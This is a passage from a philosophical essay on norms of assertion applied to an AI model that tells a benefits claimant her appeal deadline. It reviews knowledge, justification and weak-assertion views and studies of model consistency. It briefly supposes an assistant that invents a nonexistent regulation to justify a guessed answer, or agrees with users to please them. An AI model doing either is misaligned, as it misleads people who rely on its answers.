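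The explanation of the lottery has problems too. If "Your ticket lost" is misleading because the hearer already knows the odds, then "Your ticket almost certainly lost" should be misleading too. Williamson points out that it isn't. The explanation also implies that the flat claim is acceptable when the hearer doesn't know the odds. Willard-Kyle imagines explaining lotteries to a novice who has no idea what will happen to her ticket. "You lost the lottery" would tell her something new, but he still finds it improper if the speaker's only evidence is the odds.

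Weiner's treatment of Moore's sentences is more convincing, though it relies on hearers expecting speakers to have the kind of grounds that usually give knowledge. The knowledge norm explains this expectation directly, whereas Weiner must derive it from facts about which grounds people usually have. Predictions remain awkward for Williamson, because it is hard to find anything wrong with Aubrey's first statement.

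Even if the truth norm is incomplete, it matters whether an assertion is true, regardless of the speaker's grounds. If the French attack at four o'clock, Aubrey was wrong, however sound his judgement. Some philosophers, including McKinnon, conclude that truth is the goal of assertion and not its rule. This distinction has practical consequences in the deadline case. Mara wants a true answer, and she loses her appeal if she acts on a false one, however it was produced. But the company doesn't know in advance which answers are true, so it has to use evidence to decide which to let through. The truth norm requires evidence only indirectly, as a way of getting to the truth.

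### Unlucky speakers

A careful speaker can break both norms through bad luck alone, like the clerk who read the official page just after an amendment. McKinnon gives a similar example in which she tells a new colleague that the departmental meeting starts at 3:30, as her memo says, when it has been moved to 4:00 and no one has announced the change. Many people feel that she did nothing wrong.

Williamson and other defenders of the knowledge norm give McKinnon the same excuse as the clerk. A driver with a faulty speedometer may break the speed limit without deserving blame, but the limit still applies to her. On this view, McKinnon isn't to blame because she reasonably believed she knew the time, but the rule still required her to know it.

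Benton supports this reply with experiments by Turri and Peter Blouw. Participants read about someone who broke a rule unintentionally. Almost all of them said that the person wasn't to blame, but roughly half also denied that the person had broken the rule, which contradicted the story. When asked whether the person had broken it unintentionally, they agreed. Benton suspects that philosophers who object to the knowledge norm are making the same mistake. The results suggest that judgements about blame are poor evidence against the norm, but they are not evidence for it. The story states the rule, so it is clear which participants were wrong, whereas philosophers disagree about what the rule for assertion is.

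Critics also complain that the excuse is too general. Someone might propose that speakers must be absolutely certain of what they assert, and then excuse everyone who reasonably felt certain. If almost any demanding norm can be defended this way, the defense gives little support to any of them. McKinnon instead compares assertion to gambling. Whether a bet is sensible doesn't depend on whether it wins, so a gambler who loses a sensible bet has made no mistake and needs no excuse.

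A defender could point out that the gambler has nothing to take back, whereas McKinnon should correct the time once she hears about the change. This suggests that something was wrong with her answer, even if she was not to blame. A critic can reply that she acquires a duty to correct it only when she learns that it is false. This example alone can't settle the matter, and the excuse reply seems best understood as a way to defend the knowledge norm once other evidence has made it attractive.

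The excuse covers only speakers who reasonably think they know. Benton concludes that people who want to follow the norm should not assert something when they judge that they don't know it.

### Moore's paradox in language models

To hold back in this way, a speaker needs some grasp of what assertion requires. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models for this grasp using Moore's paradox. Eleven had downloadable weights and came from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

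They started with 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added three endings to each. One was harmless ("but that's okay"), one made the sentence Moorean ("but I don't believe that") and one contradicted it ("but it isn't"). They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and to judge whether it made sense. Taken together, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them.

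The models were responding to more than familiar wording, since each model family accepted the reworded Moorean sentences no more often than the originals. In another test, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet because a teacher has asked her to, then adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't absurd, because she isn't asserting what the worksheet says. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentences.

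Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what a speaker in Robin's position could say. They described 12 situations and had the models rate how likely Robin was to say each of four things. Separately, they told the models what Robin had said and had them rate how likely each situation was. If a hearer interprets people by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of ratings should be consistent, but for most of the models they weren't. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe that it is. Many of the models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" and predicted that she would say it was unsafe. Yet when told that she had said this Moorean sentence, the same models inferred that she was in exactly that situation.

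Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, apparently recalling the paradox and applying a rule about it. The researchers conclude that the models learned it "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

All the sentences used "I don't believe", so the study is better evidence about a belief requirement than about the knowledge norm. Most of the models were fairly small, and the researchers acknowledge that larger commercial ones may behave differently. Written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer. The results are hard to apply to Mara mainly because the models were judging Robin's statements, not their own, so a model could pass every test and still give Mara a deadline it had no grounds for.

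### Knowing without believing

Whether an AI could satisfy the knowledge norm depends partly on what knowledge is. Most epistemologists think it requires at least a true belief that is held on good grounds and isn't true by luck. If they are right, and models have no beliefs, then the assistant violates the norm even when it takes the deadline straight from the regulation in force. We then couldn't use the norm to tell a careful assistant from a careless one. Two philosophers have argued that assertion doesn't require belief, though neither had AI in mind. Both were trying to account for selfless assertions, in which someone tells others what the evidence supports but can't believe it themselves.

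Willard-Kyle proposes that speakers should assert only what they are in a position to know, which means roughly that they meet every condition for knowledge except belief. He describes a hypochondriac whose tests are all clear and whose doctor says he is healthy, but who can't believe that he doesn't have the flu. The man doesn't know that he is free of it, but someone else with the same evidence could. Nobody can be in a position to know a falsehood, so this norm also requires assertions to be true. Being in a position to know also means needing no further inquiry, so someone who would have to look up the capital of Estonia isn't in a position to know what it is.

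His norm still forbids lottery claims and Moorean sentences, because the speaker can't know them, rather than merely doesn't. Someone with only the odds to go on can't know that a ticket lost, however firmly he believes it. Moorean sentences are more complicated, because the hypochondriac may be in a position to know that he doesn't have the flu and in a position to know that he doesn't know this, but he can't know both at once. Willard-Kyle therefore has to accept that being in a position to know each of two things doesn't always put you in a position to know them together. He compares this to an author who knows every statement in her book but has grounds to admit in the preface that it must contain a mistake.

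The comparison helps the company somewhat. It expects about ten errors in every hundred answers, but this doesn't show that the other ninety fall short of knowledge, any more than the preface shows that the author knows nothing. Whether an answer amounts to knowledge depends on the support for that answer. Suppose a search has put the current regulation into the assistant's working text. A person who read the same page could know that Mara has 30 days, so the assistant seems to be in a position to know it too. A regulation that it could have searched for but didn't is like the case of the capital of Estonia. If the assistant answers from training alone, its evidence is much harder to identify. Willard-Kyle leaves open what exactly determines someone's epistemic position, and the claim that a thing without a mind could have one goes a step further.

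Willard-Kyle also treats the norm as a convention among present-day English speakers that solves a coordination problem. If some people assert whatever is probable and others assert only what is certain, hearers can't tell how much to change their minds. Mara has this problem with a single speaker, because the assistant might state a deadline it had guessed as flatly as one it had found in the regulation.

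Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, keeps Williamson's norm but denies that knowledge requires belief. He argues from eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no beliefs or other psychological states, which he regards as an empirical hypothesis that might be true. If it were true, scientists could discover this, and successful science gives us knowledge. People could then know that there are no beliefs, so knowledge can't require belief. A defender of the traditional view can reply that eliminative materialism could be true without being discoverable. If knowledge does require belief, then in a world without beliefs nobody knows anything, including that eliminative materialism is true. Tebben's argument seems to assume that this is wrong, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already doubt the belief requirement.

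He replaces belief with commitment, which is a normative status rather than a state of mind. Someone who buys a shirt on credit commits to paying the bill. Similarly, someone committed to a claim may not reason or act as though it were false, and needs some indication that it is true before properly taking on the commitment. Asserting the claim is one way to take on the commitment, so a speaker can come to satisfy the knowledge norm in the act of speaking, just as a general who tells Private Smith "You are now Lieutenant Smith" knows it only once he has said it. People who commit themselves to a claim without good grounds don't thereby know it.

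For an AI, this replaces the dispute about belief with the earlier one about whether software can have obligations. The company can have them, so perhaps the commitment to "30 days" is the company's. But nobody there has looked up Mara's deadline, and any evidence for it is in the text the assistant used. Tebben's account leaves open whether one party's commitment and another's evidence can add up to knowledge.

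Much of this makes no difference to Mara. Belief and commitment matter only if the assistant had good grounds for its answer, and in that case the answer serves her well whether or not we call it knowledge. If the assistant guessed, it didn't know the deadline and wasn't in a position to know it, even if it has beliefs.

### Asking the same question again

It can be hard to tell whether a correct answer rested on good grounds or on luck. Many epistemologists require knowledge to be safe, meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock fails this condition, because she could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong. Researchers can ask a model the same question again, or reword it slightly, and see whether the answer stays right, whereas with a person we usually have to imagine what would have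 happened if things had gone slightly differently.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with satellite images, tested each model three times on each of 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. GPT-6 Luna was much less consistent. It was right on about 40% of its individual tries but got only 19% of the questions right all three times. The six leading models gave mixed results on 13.7% of mapping questions but only 4.6% of those they could compute from recorded data, so the rate for questions about benefits could be quite different.

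A single score can hide this kind of instability. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had overlapping margins of error. But Astra solved all 25 problems in a set on every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them on all three runs.

Mara's assistant could likewise be right 90% of the time in two ways. It might always get the same ten questions wrong and the other 90 right. If the company asked all hundred questions three times, it would then get three correct answers to 90 of them. Or each answer might have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of three correct answers to a question would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the company would expect three correct answers to about 73 questions. Under the truth norm, both assistants get the same score on the first round. Under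 the knowledge norm, the first assistant's 90 correct answers may count as knowledge, but arguably none of the second's do, because each could easily have been wrong.

Consistent answers still don't guarantee safety, which also depends on what the assistant would have said if the facts had been slightly different. Repeating or rewording the question doesn't test this, because the facts stay the same. Someone who glances at the stopped clock five times within the right minute reads the correct time all five times. An assistant that relies on the neglected official page, after the limit has gone from 30 days to 60 and back, would also say "30 days" however often anyone asked. Similarly, a model given only the odds of a lottery could say of each of a million tickets that it had lost, give the same answers every time, and be right about all but one. To find out whether the assistant's answer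 depends on the regulation, the company could replace the page the assistant reads with one that gives the limit as 14 days and see whether the answer changes.

A safe answer can also fail the test. A variant may be ambiguous or harder than the original question. If the assistant searched for the regulation the first time but not the second, a mistake on the second try doesn't show that the first answer was lucky, because the assistant reached the two answers in different ways.

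The company can run all these checks before it lets the assistant answer questions about benefits, but Mara can only ask again. If she gets "30 days" three times in a row, this may be a question the assistant always gets wrong.

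## Norms that ask only for justification

Under the justification norm, the assistant can answer a question properly even if it gets the answer wrong every time. Suppose the benefits office publishes the wrong time limit on its website, and the assistant checks the website each time before telling people "30 days". It satisfies the norm, as the clerk did when he relied on a page that an amendment had just made out of date.

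Defenders of the norm disagree about whether speakers must also believe what they assert, and whether they must be able to state their reasons. Both questions matter for an assistant that may have no beliefs and may be unable to tell where an answer came from.

### Four versions of the requirement

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge norm and proposes a "Reasonable to Believe" norm. Under this norm, speakers should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and only if that is at least part of why they assert it. They don't have to believe the claim themselves.

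Igor Douven holds that you should assert only what is rationally credible to you, meaning what it would be rational for you to believe. This resembles Lackey's norm but leaves out the speaker's motive. Suppose Mara asks the clerk, "I have 30 days, don't I?" He has just read the regulation, which gives her 30 days, but he answers "Yes, 30 days" only because he likes agreeing with people, and he would have agreed to 60. He satisfies Douven's norm but breaks Lackey's. An assistant that tends to go along with its users could do the same.

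Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides allow such norms to be overridden, for example when someone's life is at stake. His own norm requires justified belief, so a speaker who has excellent evidence for a claim but doesn't believe it must not assert it.

Mikkel Gerken thinks the strength of support a speaker needs depends on the conversation. When hearers can expect reasons, he also requires the speaker to be able to give some. A clerk who learned the time limit on a course years ago, and remembers it reliably, might be unable to give Mara any reason.

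The table compares the four views in cases where the clerk tells Mara "You have 30 days". The last column covers only Gerken's requirement about giving reasons, on the assumption that Mara can expect them.

| What lies behind the words | Lackey | Douven | Kvanvig | Gerken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He read the official page just before an amendment cut the limit | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| He reports what the regulation says but can't bring himself to believe it | Met | Met | Broken | Met |
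| He has read the regulation and believes it, but answers only to agree with Mara | Broken | Met | Met | Met |
| He remembers the limit reliably but can't say why he thinks so | Met | Met | Met | Broken |

The last row assumes that a reliable memory can make a belief reasonable after the believer has forgotten its source. On the usual view that knowledge requires belief, the knowledge norm forbids the first two assertions and permits the other two.

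### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case against the knowledge norm concerns Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher. Stella believes in creationism but recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks nobody could properly criticise her for this selfless assertion.

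Another of her cases is a paediatrician, Sebastian, who has studied vaccines for years and knows they don't cause autism. After his daughter's diagnosis, grief makes him doubt this. When a patient's parents ask him about the rumours, he recognises that his doubt probably comes from the trauma and tells them there is no connection.

A norm that permits selfless assertion suits a speaker whose beliefs are in dispute. If an assistant takes its answer from the current regulation, we can judge the answer without first settling whether the assistant believes anything. Under Kvanvig's norm, we would have to settle that. Anthropic's standard, that a model should sincerely assert only what it believes, also seems to rule out a reply like Stella's.

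Lackey's norm doesn't fit the assistant perfectly, though. It is reasonable for Stella to believe in evolution partly because she can weigh evidence and form beliefs. We don't say it is reasonable for a filing cabinet to believe what is in its files, and if the assistant can't have beliefs at all, perhaps nothing is reasonable for it to believe either. For machines, the norm could instead require that the available evidence would make the claim reasonable for a person to believe, and that the machine gives its answer because of that evidence. Swapping the page the assistant reads, as in the test for safety, would check whether its answer depends on the evidence.

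Simion defends the knowledge norm against the Stella case in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*. She agrees that Stella deserves no blame, but thinks this is because Stella's duty as a teacher overrides the norm of assertion, which she still breaks. Similarly, if you promise to meet a friend for lunch but take an injured stranger to hospital instead, you have still broken a promise. To satisfy the norm, Stella would have to tell the class that she doesn't know how our species arose and that she believes God created people but has no scientific evidence for it. Simion thinks that would be a terrible biology lesson, though nobody would object if Stella said the same thing to her mother.

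This explains why we don't blame Stella. It is less convincing about what she did, since it implies that she broke a norm of assertion by telling children something true and well supported. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an assistant whose job is to tell people what the evidence supports, because both sides can agree that it should report the regulation.

### Simion's scoreboard

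Douven's norm is that you should assert only what it is rational for you to believe. He argues that it is simpler than the knowledge norm because it follows from a principle everyone accepts, that you should do only what it is rational for you to do. This principle implies that you should assert only what it is rational for you to assert. Douven then borrows Jonathan Adler's idea that believing something is asserting it to yourself. So if it is rational to assert a claim, it is rational to assert it to yourself, and therefore to believe it.

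Simion points out that this leaves open what it is rational to believe. Douven thinks it is rational to believe a claim when you have the sort of justification that knowledge requires, whether or not the claim is true. Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what you know, and with his answer the same argument leads to the knowledge norm, so the argument favors neither side.

The two norms also account for the lottery case about equally well. Douven holds that before the draw it isn't even rationally credible that a given ticket will lose, so his norm also forbids asserting that it will. If he is right, a company may not be able to satisfy a justification norm by citing its assistant's success rate.

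Simion thinks the knowledge norm better explains Moore's sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". Douven first suggested that they sound odd because people rarely hear them. He later conceded that "John seeks a unicorn" is also rare but doesn't sound odd in the same way. He then argued, from some assumptions about rational degrees of belief, that nobody can rationally believe a Moorean sentence. But ordinary speakers hear the oddity immediately, without working through a proof. Simion adds that breaking a norm of assertion doesn't usually make a sentence sound paradoxical. For example, asserting that two plus two is five breaks a norm, but the sentence sounds false rather than paradoxical.

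On her account, Moorean sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sound paradoxical because the first half suggests that the speaker knows it is raining and the second half denies that they know. Douven can't give this explanation, because you can admit without contradiction that you don't know something you have good reason to believe. For example, someone with an irrational fear of flying might say that they have good reason to believe flying is safe but don't know that it is.

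The two sides also disagree about what a speaker should do after an unlucky mistake. In an example of Williamson's, someone looks out at what appears to be snow and says that there is snow outside, but a film crew has covered the ground with foam. Kvanvig argues that this speaker should take back what he said but needn't apologise for having said it, whereas someone who had no grounds at all should regret making the assertion. He concludes that only the second speaker broke the norm, because norms of assertion govern the act and not its content.

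Simion replies that a speaker can't take back the content alone. A speaker takes on a commitment only by asserting, promising or otherwise doing something with the words "there is snow outside", so withdrawing the commitment means withdrawing the assertion. In her view, the two speakers differ only in whether they are to blame. Kvanvig could answer that we withdraw from proper acts too, as when unexpected work makes us cancel a promise to go to a party. Simion thinks that case is different because the work outweighs the original reason for the promise without removing it, whereas learning about the foam destroys the speaker's reason for his claim.

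Her final argument appeals to the purpose of assertion. We mostly assert things to give other people true beliefs or knowledge, and a well-justified falsehood gives them neither. The norm of assertion should serve that purpose, just as speed limits serve to get people to their destinations safely. Mara's case supports this, since she misses the deadline even if the mistake was reasonable. But speakers have no equivalent of a speedometer and can check whether a claim is true only by looking at their evidence, so a norm about evidence might be easier to follow and still serve the same purpose.

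### A diagnosis the doctor can't explain

Lackey also argues that knowing something isn't always enough to make it proper to assert it. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills 2024) quotes and criticises her main example. Matilda, a cancer specialist, orders scans for Derek, a patient with severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives Derek this diagnosis, which is correct.

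Lackey calls Matilda's knowledge second-hand because it comes entirely from Nancy, and isolated because Matilda knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey thinks this makes it improper for Matilda to give the diagnosis flatly, because as Derek's oncologist she should be able to explain or justify it at least in part.

Lackey's verdicts on Sebastian and Matilda seem odd together. Benton points out in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* that Lackey seems committed to saying that an expert does better to have first-hand evidence for a claim she doesn't believe than to know it from a colleague. But the two verdicts may follow from a consistent principle, since Sebastian can explain to the parents why vaccines don't cause autism, while Matilda can't explain anything to Derek. If that is the difference, Lackey's experts have to meet something like Gerken's requirement.

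Bird and Hills report that two critics of the example, Simion and Joshua Anderson, deny that Matilda knows the diagnosis. Benton notes that Lackey later made Nancy a very competent colleague instead of a student, which makes it easier to accept that Matilda knows. He thinks our reaction to the revised case depends on what Derek came for. If Derek wanted any qualified oncologist to assess his scans, he got that, but if he wanted Matilda's own opinion, she misled him by appearing to give it.

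Benton then puts Nancy in the room during the appointment. Matilda says the same words on the same basis, but they no longer seem improper, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton argues that the problem can't have been Matilda's evidence, since that hasn't changed.

Bird and Hills go further and deny that experts have any special duty of this kind. They describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the conclusion when a blood test is straightforward, and includes the underlying data when the test needs expert interpretation. Laboratory staff, and increasingly automated systems, carry out the simple analyses. If the laboratory reports that a patient is anaemic, she can surely tell him so without seeing the data, which would lead her to the same result. Medicine and science depend on specialists passing on results they haven't checked themselves.

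Bird and Hills accept that audiences sometimes have a right to more. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He has neglected his job and knows about the seal only because a colleague told him that morning. They agree that the committee could feel cheated, since it had invited him to use his expertise on that question. But an engineer who mentions the same fact in passing, while testifying about the safety of nuclear plants, does nothing wrong.

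This suggests that an AI that is right but can't say why may sometimes give an expert's answer. It could do what the laboratory does if people had established that it was reliable on questions of that kind and sent unusual cases to someone who could assess them. The haematologist knows which kind of result she is getting. Mara doesn't, because the assistant words its answers the same way whether the question was easy or hard. And if the company advertises an expert in benefits law, it invites her to expect what the committee expected of the manager, even though nobody with that expertise is available to take her questions.

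If Derek asks for details, Matilda will have to admit that she has none, but the assistant will probably produce a plausible explanation, whether or not that explanation had anything to do with its answer. If it guessed "30 days", it may justify the guess by citing a regulation that doesn't exist. So asking whether the assistant can give reasons is too weak a test. The reasons also have to be good and have to be the ones that led to the answer.

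### Reliability and reasons

Internalists about justification hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can access the reasons for it. Externalists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't access the reasons for it. Hila (2025) gives both views a role in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. He argues that societies need reliable ways to pass knowledge on, but that someone must first establish the knowledge by understanding the reasons for it. Most people who use Pythagoras's theorem have never worked through a proof, but they can rely on it because other people have.

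Hila thinks language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but lack what he calls reflective knowledge because they have no access to the reasons that justify it. He doesn't object to relying on them in itself, but fears that people will stop learning those reasons, which would leave nobody able to correct the knowledge everyone relies on.

Hila's paper is dated November 2024, so its general claims about what models can't do are old for this field, but the distinction is still useful. An assistant that is right about nearly every deadline could be as good a transmitter as a textbook, but if the law changes, someone or something still has to detect that its answers no longer follow from the regulation. The assistant doesn't have to do this itself, since an official could, or another program that compares each answer with its source.

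In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) formalize such a comparison using three stores of information. The first contains the facts and rules that the people responsible for the system accept about its subject, the second contains what the system has extracted from its sources, and the third contains the messages in its current working text and whatever follows from them. A claim has positive status in a store if the store supports the claim but not its negation. A store can also support only the negation, both, or neither.

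A claim that the system makes in a message counts as reliable if it meets all of these conditions:

- The message actually asserts the claim, and doesn't merely mention it.
- The message has positive status in the working text.
- The claim has positive status in the accepted facts and rules.
- The source item behind the message has positive status in the extracted information.
- That source item supports this particular claim.

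In their example, an assistant helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The rule is that a draft is ready if its photograph is acceptable, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. The first draft has passed all three checks, so the message "The first draft is ready" meets every condition. But a faulty rule in the working text doesn't distinguish which draft the checks were about, so it also produces "The second draft is ready". That message has positive status in the working text too, but nothing in the accepted facts or the sources covers whether the second draft is ready, so the claim is unreliable however confidently the assistant makes it.

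Alglave and Cousot add further checks that must pass before the system acts on a message. The evidence must be current, the system must have the necessary authority, and the rules must permit the action. If Oma edits the form after the checks, the result may still be true of the old draft, but the system can't use it to mark the new draft as ready.

The same test applies to Mara's deadline. Suppose the assistant has read a page that gives the limit as 30 days, but an amendment this morning cut it to 14. The working text and the source support its answer of 30 days, but the accepted rules contradict it, so the answer fails. If the assistant guessed 30 days and happened to be right, the accepted rules support the answer but no source does, so it fails again. The test is therefore stricter than Lackey's norm and closer to the knowledge norm, although it doesn't require the assistant to believe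 anything and doesn't depend on the assistant's own account of its reasons.

Supplying the accepted rules is the difficult part, and Alglave and Cousot take them as given, along with the decisions about which source supports which claim. If the company's copy of the regulations is out of date, the wrong deadline will pass the test. The neglected page that happens to give the right limit will also pass, unless the company refuses to count old pages as support.

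### What both sides can take for granted

Perhaps no single standard suits every conversation. Sanford Goldberg argues that how much support an assertion needs depends on what the speaker and hearer can reasonably assume they both believe about the conversation, including what the hearer needs the information for and how good the available information is likely to be. The belief has to be mutual, so a speaker can't lower the standard by privately deciding that a rough answer will do.

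Suppose Mara is looking at a photograph of a sunflower and idly asks the assistant how tall they grow. Both can assume that she wants a rough figure and that nothing important depends on the answer. A general idea of the subject is enough for the assistant to say "About two metres", and it needn't consult an expert first.

When she asks how long she has to appeal, she has said that she received a refusal, so it is obvious that she may act on the answer and could lose money if it is wrong. The question also obviously has an exact answer that someone could look up, so she can reasonably assume that anyone who tells her flatly "30 days" has looked it up or is otherwise sure of it. On Goldberg's view, the assistant therefore needs much better support for this answer than for the one about sunflowers, even if it is right nine times in ten on both subjects.

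The company knows about that record but Mara doesn't, so the belief isn't mutual and the record can't lower the standard for her. If everyone knew that assistants often guess at deadlines, Goldberg's view might permit an unhedged answer that it now forbids. The answer would then be proper, but Mara would have little reason to plan her appeal around it.

It can also be unclear from a question how much depends on the answer. A law student revising for an exam might ask about the same time limit as Mara in almost the same words. A clerk could often tell them apart by the letter in Mara's hand, but the assistant may have only a single line of text. It could ask what the answer is for, or apply the stricter standard to any question people commonly ask before an important decision.

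### The case for weak assertion

Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, think most philosophers have set the standard for assertion far too high. They argue that you may sometimes assert a claim that you don't know, and even one that you think is probably false. In one case, Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance it will be Indian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." This seems ordinary. In another case, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. When asked who will win, Jill says "It'll be Claire", although Claire's chance is only one in four.

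Small doubts can also add up. If 98 people have accepted an invitation and each has an independent 1% chance of not coming, the chance that they all come is 0.99^98, or about 37%. The host can still tell someone who asks that there will be 98 guests.

Mandelkern and Dorst also look at how people ask for assertions and report them. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get someone to say "Joe will win", but "What are you certain of about the election?" is strange. Someone who hears Liam's answer can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian, but not that Liam is sure of it. "How do you know?" is often a fair reply to an assertion, but it would be absurd if Liam had just said that he didn't know and was only giving his opinion because someone pressed him.

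Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk reply that such remarks as "Joe will win" are predictions or guesses, or that they contain an unspoken "I think". Mandelkern and Dorst answer that "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine while "Joe will win, but I don't know" doesn't, so the two can't mean the same. They are willing to distinguish guesses from assertions, but say their opponents must do so without assuming that assertions have a stronger norm.

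That is a fair demand, but it is easier to meet in some cases than in others. They describe a quiz contestant who says he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells him to guess, and he says "The war started in 1760". Nobody will treat this answer as more than a guess, because the host asked for one. Liam's remark is better evidence, because the only sign that it is a guess is that nobody could be sure what John would choose.

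Mandelkern and Dorst propose replacing the knowledge norm with a norm that people should say what they believe, where belief can itself be weak. Belief and assertion both involve a trade-off between being accurate and being informative. "He'll bring food" is more likely to be true than "He'll bring Indian", but you learn almost nothing from it. "30 days" is more useful to Mara than "a few weeks" if it is right.

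This doesn't mean the assistant may guess at Mara's deadline. Mandelkern and Dorst hold that standards for assertion vary with context and tend to be low where everyone realises that nobody can be certain, which is why so many of their examples are about the future. Mara's deadline is different because someone can look it up. A wrong answer would also do Mara far more harm than an unexpected curry would do Liam's friends.

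If assertion is as weak as Mandelkern and Dorst think, however, hearers can conclude less from it. Mara could infer from "You have 30 days" only that the assistant leans towards that answer, which doesn't justify leaving the appeal until the fourth week. She could ask "Are you sure?", which Mandelkern and Dorst regard as an ordinary response to an assertion. But she is unlikely to ask unless she already suspects that the assistant might only lean towards such a definite answer.

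## What people expect of human and machine speakers

How much Mara can infer from "You have 30 days" depends partly on what people demand of speakers. Philosophers on all sides claim to describe ordinary practice, but most have consulted only their own intuitions. Since 2013, experimenters have asked large numbers of ordinary speakers. Their results for human speakers conflict, and the few results for chatbots suggest that people demand more of a machine than of a person.

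### Mallory's coffee and Jill's car

In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), Turri tested the knowledge norm by giving 193 people in the United States one of four short stories about Mallory. In one, she manages a coffee shop and a customer asks whether the coffee is from Colombia. Some participants read that Mallory knows it is, and others that she doesn't know whether it is. They then rated the statement "Mallory should say that the coffee is from Colombia". Across the four stories, 94% agreed at least somewhat when she knew the answer, compared with 4% when she didn't.

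This doesn't yet favour the knowledge norm over the justification norm. Someone who "doesn't know whether" the coffee is Colombian probably has no view about it and no evidence either way, so under the justification norm, too, she shouldn't say that it is. Turri therefore ran the coffee story twice more, once adding that Mallory believes the coffee is Colombian and once that she has evidence that it is. When she had the belief, average agreement on a scale from 1 to 6 was 5.50 with knowledge and 2.53 without it. When she had the evidence, the averages were 5.69 and 3.19. Knowledge still made a large difference, but Turri didn't specify how good her evidence was, and the two sides disagree mainly about speakers whose evidence is good.

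In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people think a speaker should assert something he has good grounds to believe, even if it is false. His first study recruited 495 people and analysed the answers of 461. They read about Bob, who has good grounds for thinking that his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version he is right, and in the other she has switched to a German car. Participants answered yes or no to whether Bob should say, if prompted, that Jill drives an American car.

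The second study gave 596 recruits a story set at an airport. A woman asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. Depending on the version, he has either found the flight on the departures list or can't find it there and has a hunch. Kneer asked some participants whether Carlos "should have said" this and others whether it "was appropriate" for him to say it, but the wording made no significant difference. The table gives the share who approved of the assertion.

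| The speaker's position | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has good reasons, but the claim is false | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos has read the departures list | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos has only a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

Kneer concludes that speakers in all three countries need good reasons for what they assert, but don't have to know that it's true or even be right. Bob is in a similar position to the clerk who read the official page before hearing of the amendment, so most of these participants would presumably approve of the clerk's answer too.

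An earlier paper, Kneer's *The norm of assertion* (2018), also used the stopped-clock case. June tells a friend the time from a station clock that stopped weeks ago but happens to be right. Kneer asked American participants whether she should say it, and 95% said yes, though only 38% thought she knew the time. This is harder to square with the knowledge norm than with the truth norm, because her answer is true.

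### What "should" means

In 2013, Turri had found the opposite about false assertions. In his story, a watch collector owns too many watches to remember, so she keeps a detailed inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. The inventory lists one, but this is one of its rare errors. Over 80% of participants said she should not tell her guest that she has the watch.

Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, attributes participants' answers to an ambiguity in the word "should", which can express either what a rule requires or what would achieve someone's aim. If you are driving to the station and about to take the wrong road, a passenger may say that you should turn left, though no rule forbids you to go straight on. Participants know that the collector doesn't have the watch and can assume that she wants to tell the truth, so they may be picking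 the answer that would achieve that aim.

Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann checked this by repeating Turri's experiment and asking the people who had said no what they meant. As Graham reports, 64% of those who had to choose between two explanations said the collector would fail in her intention to tell the truth even if she broke no rule. Another 35% said she would also break a rule. Marsili and Wiegmann then rewrote the story so that she had already answered and it was too late for advice, and asked what she should or should not have said. This time 77.5% sided with her.

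In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel asked about permission directly. In their version, the collector consults an electronic database and tells her guest that she has the watch, but the database has malfunctioned. They suspected that Turri had influenced people by mentioning that the collector knew her records were imperfect, so they included this detail for only some participants. The table shows how many of the 213 participants answered yes in each group.

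| What the story says about the database | Should she tell her guest? | Was she permitted to tell her guest? |
|---|---|---|
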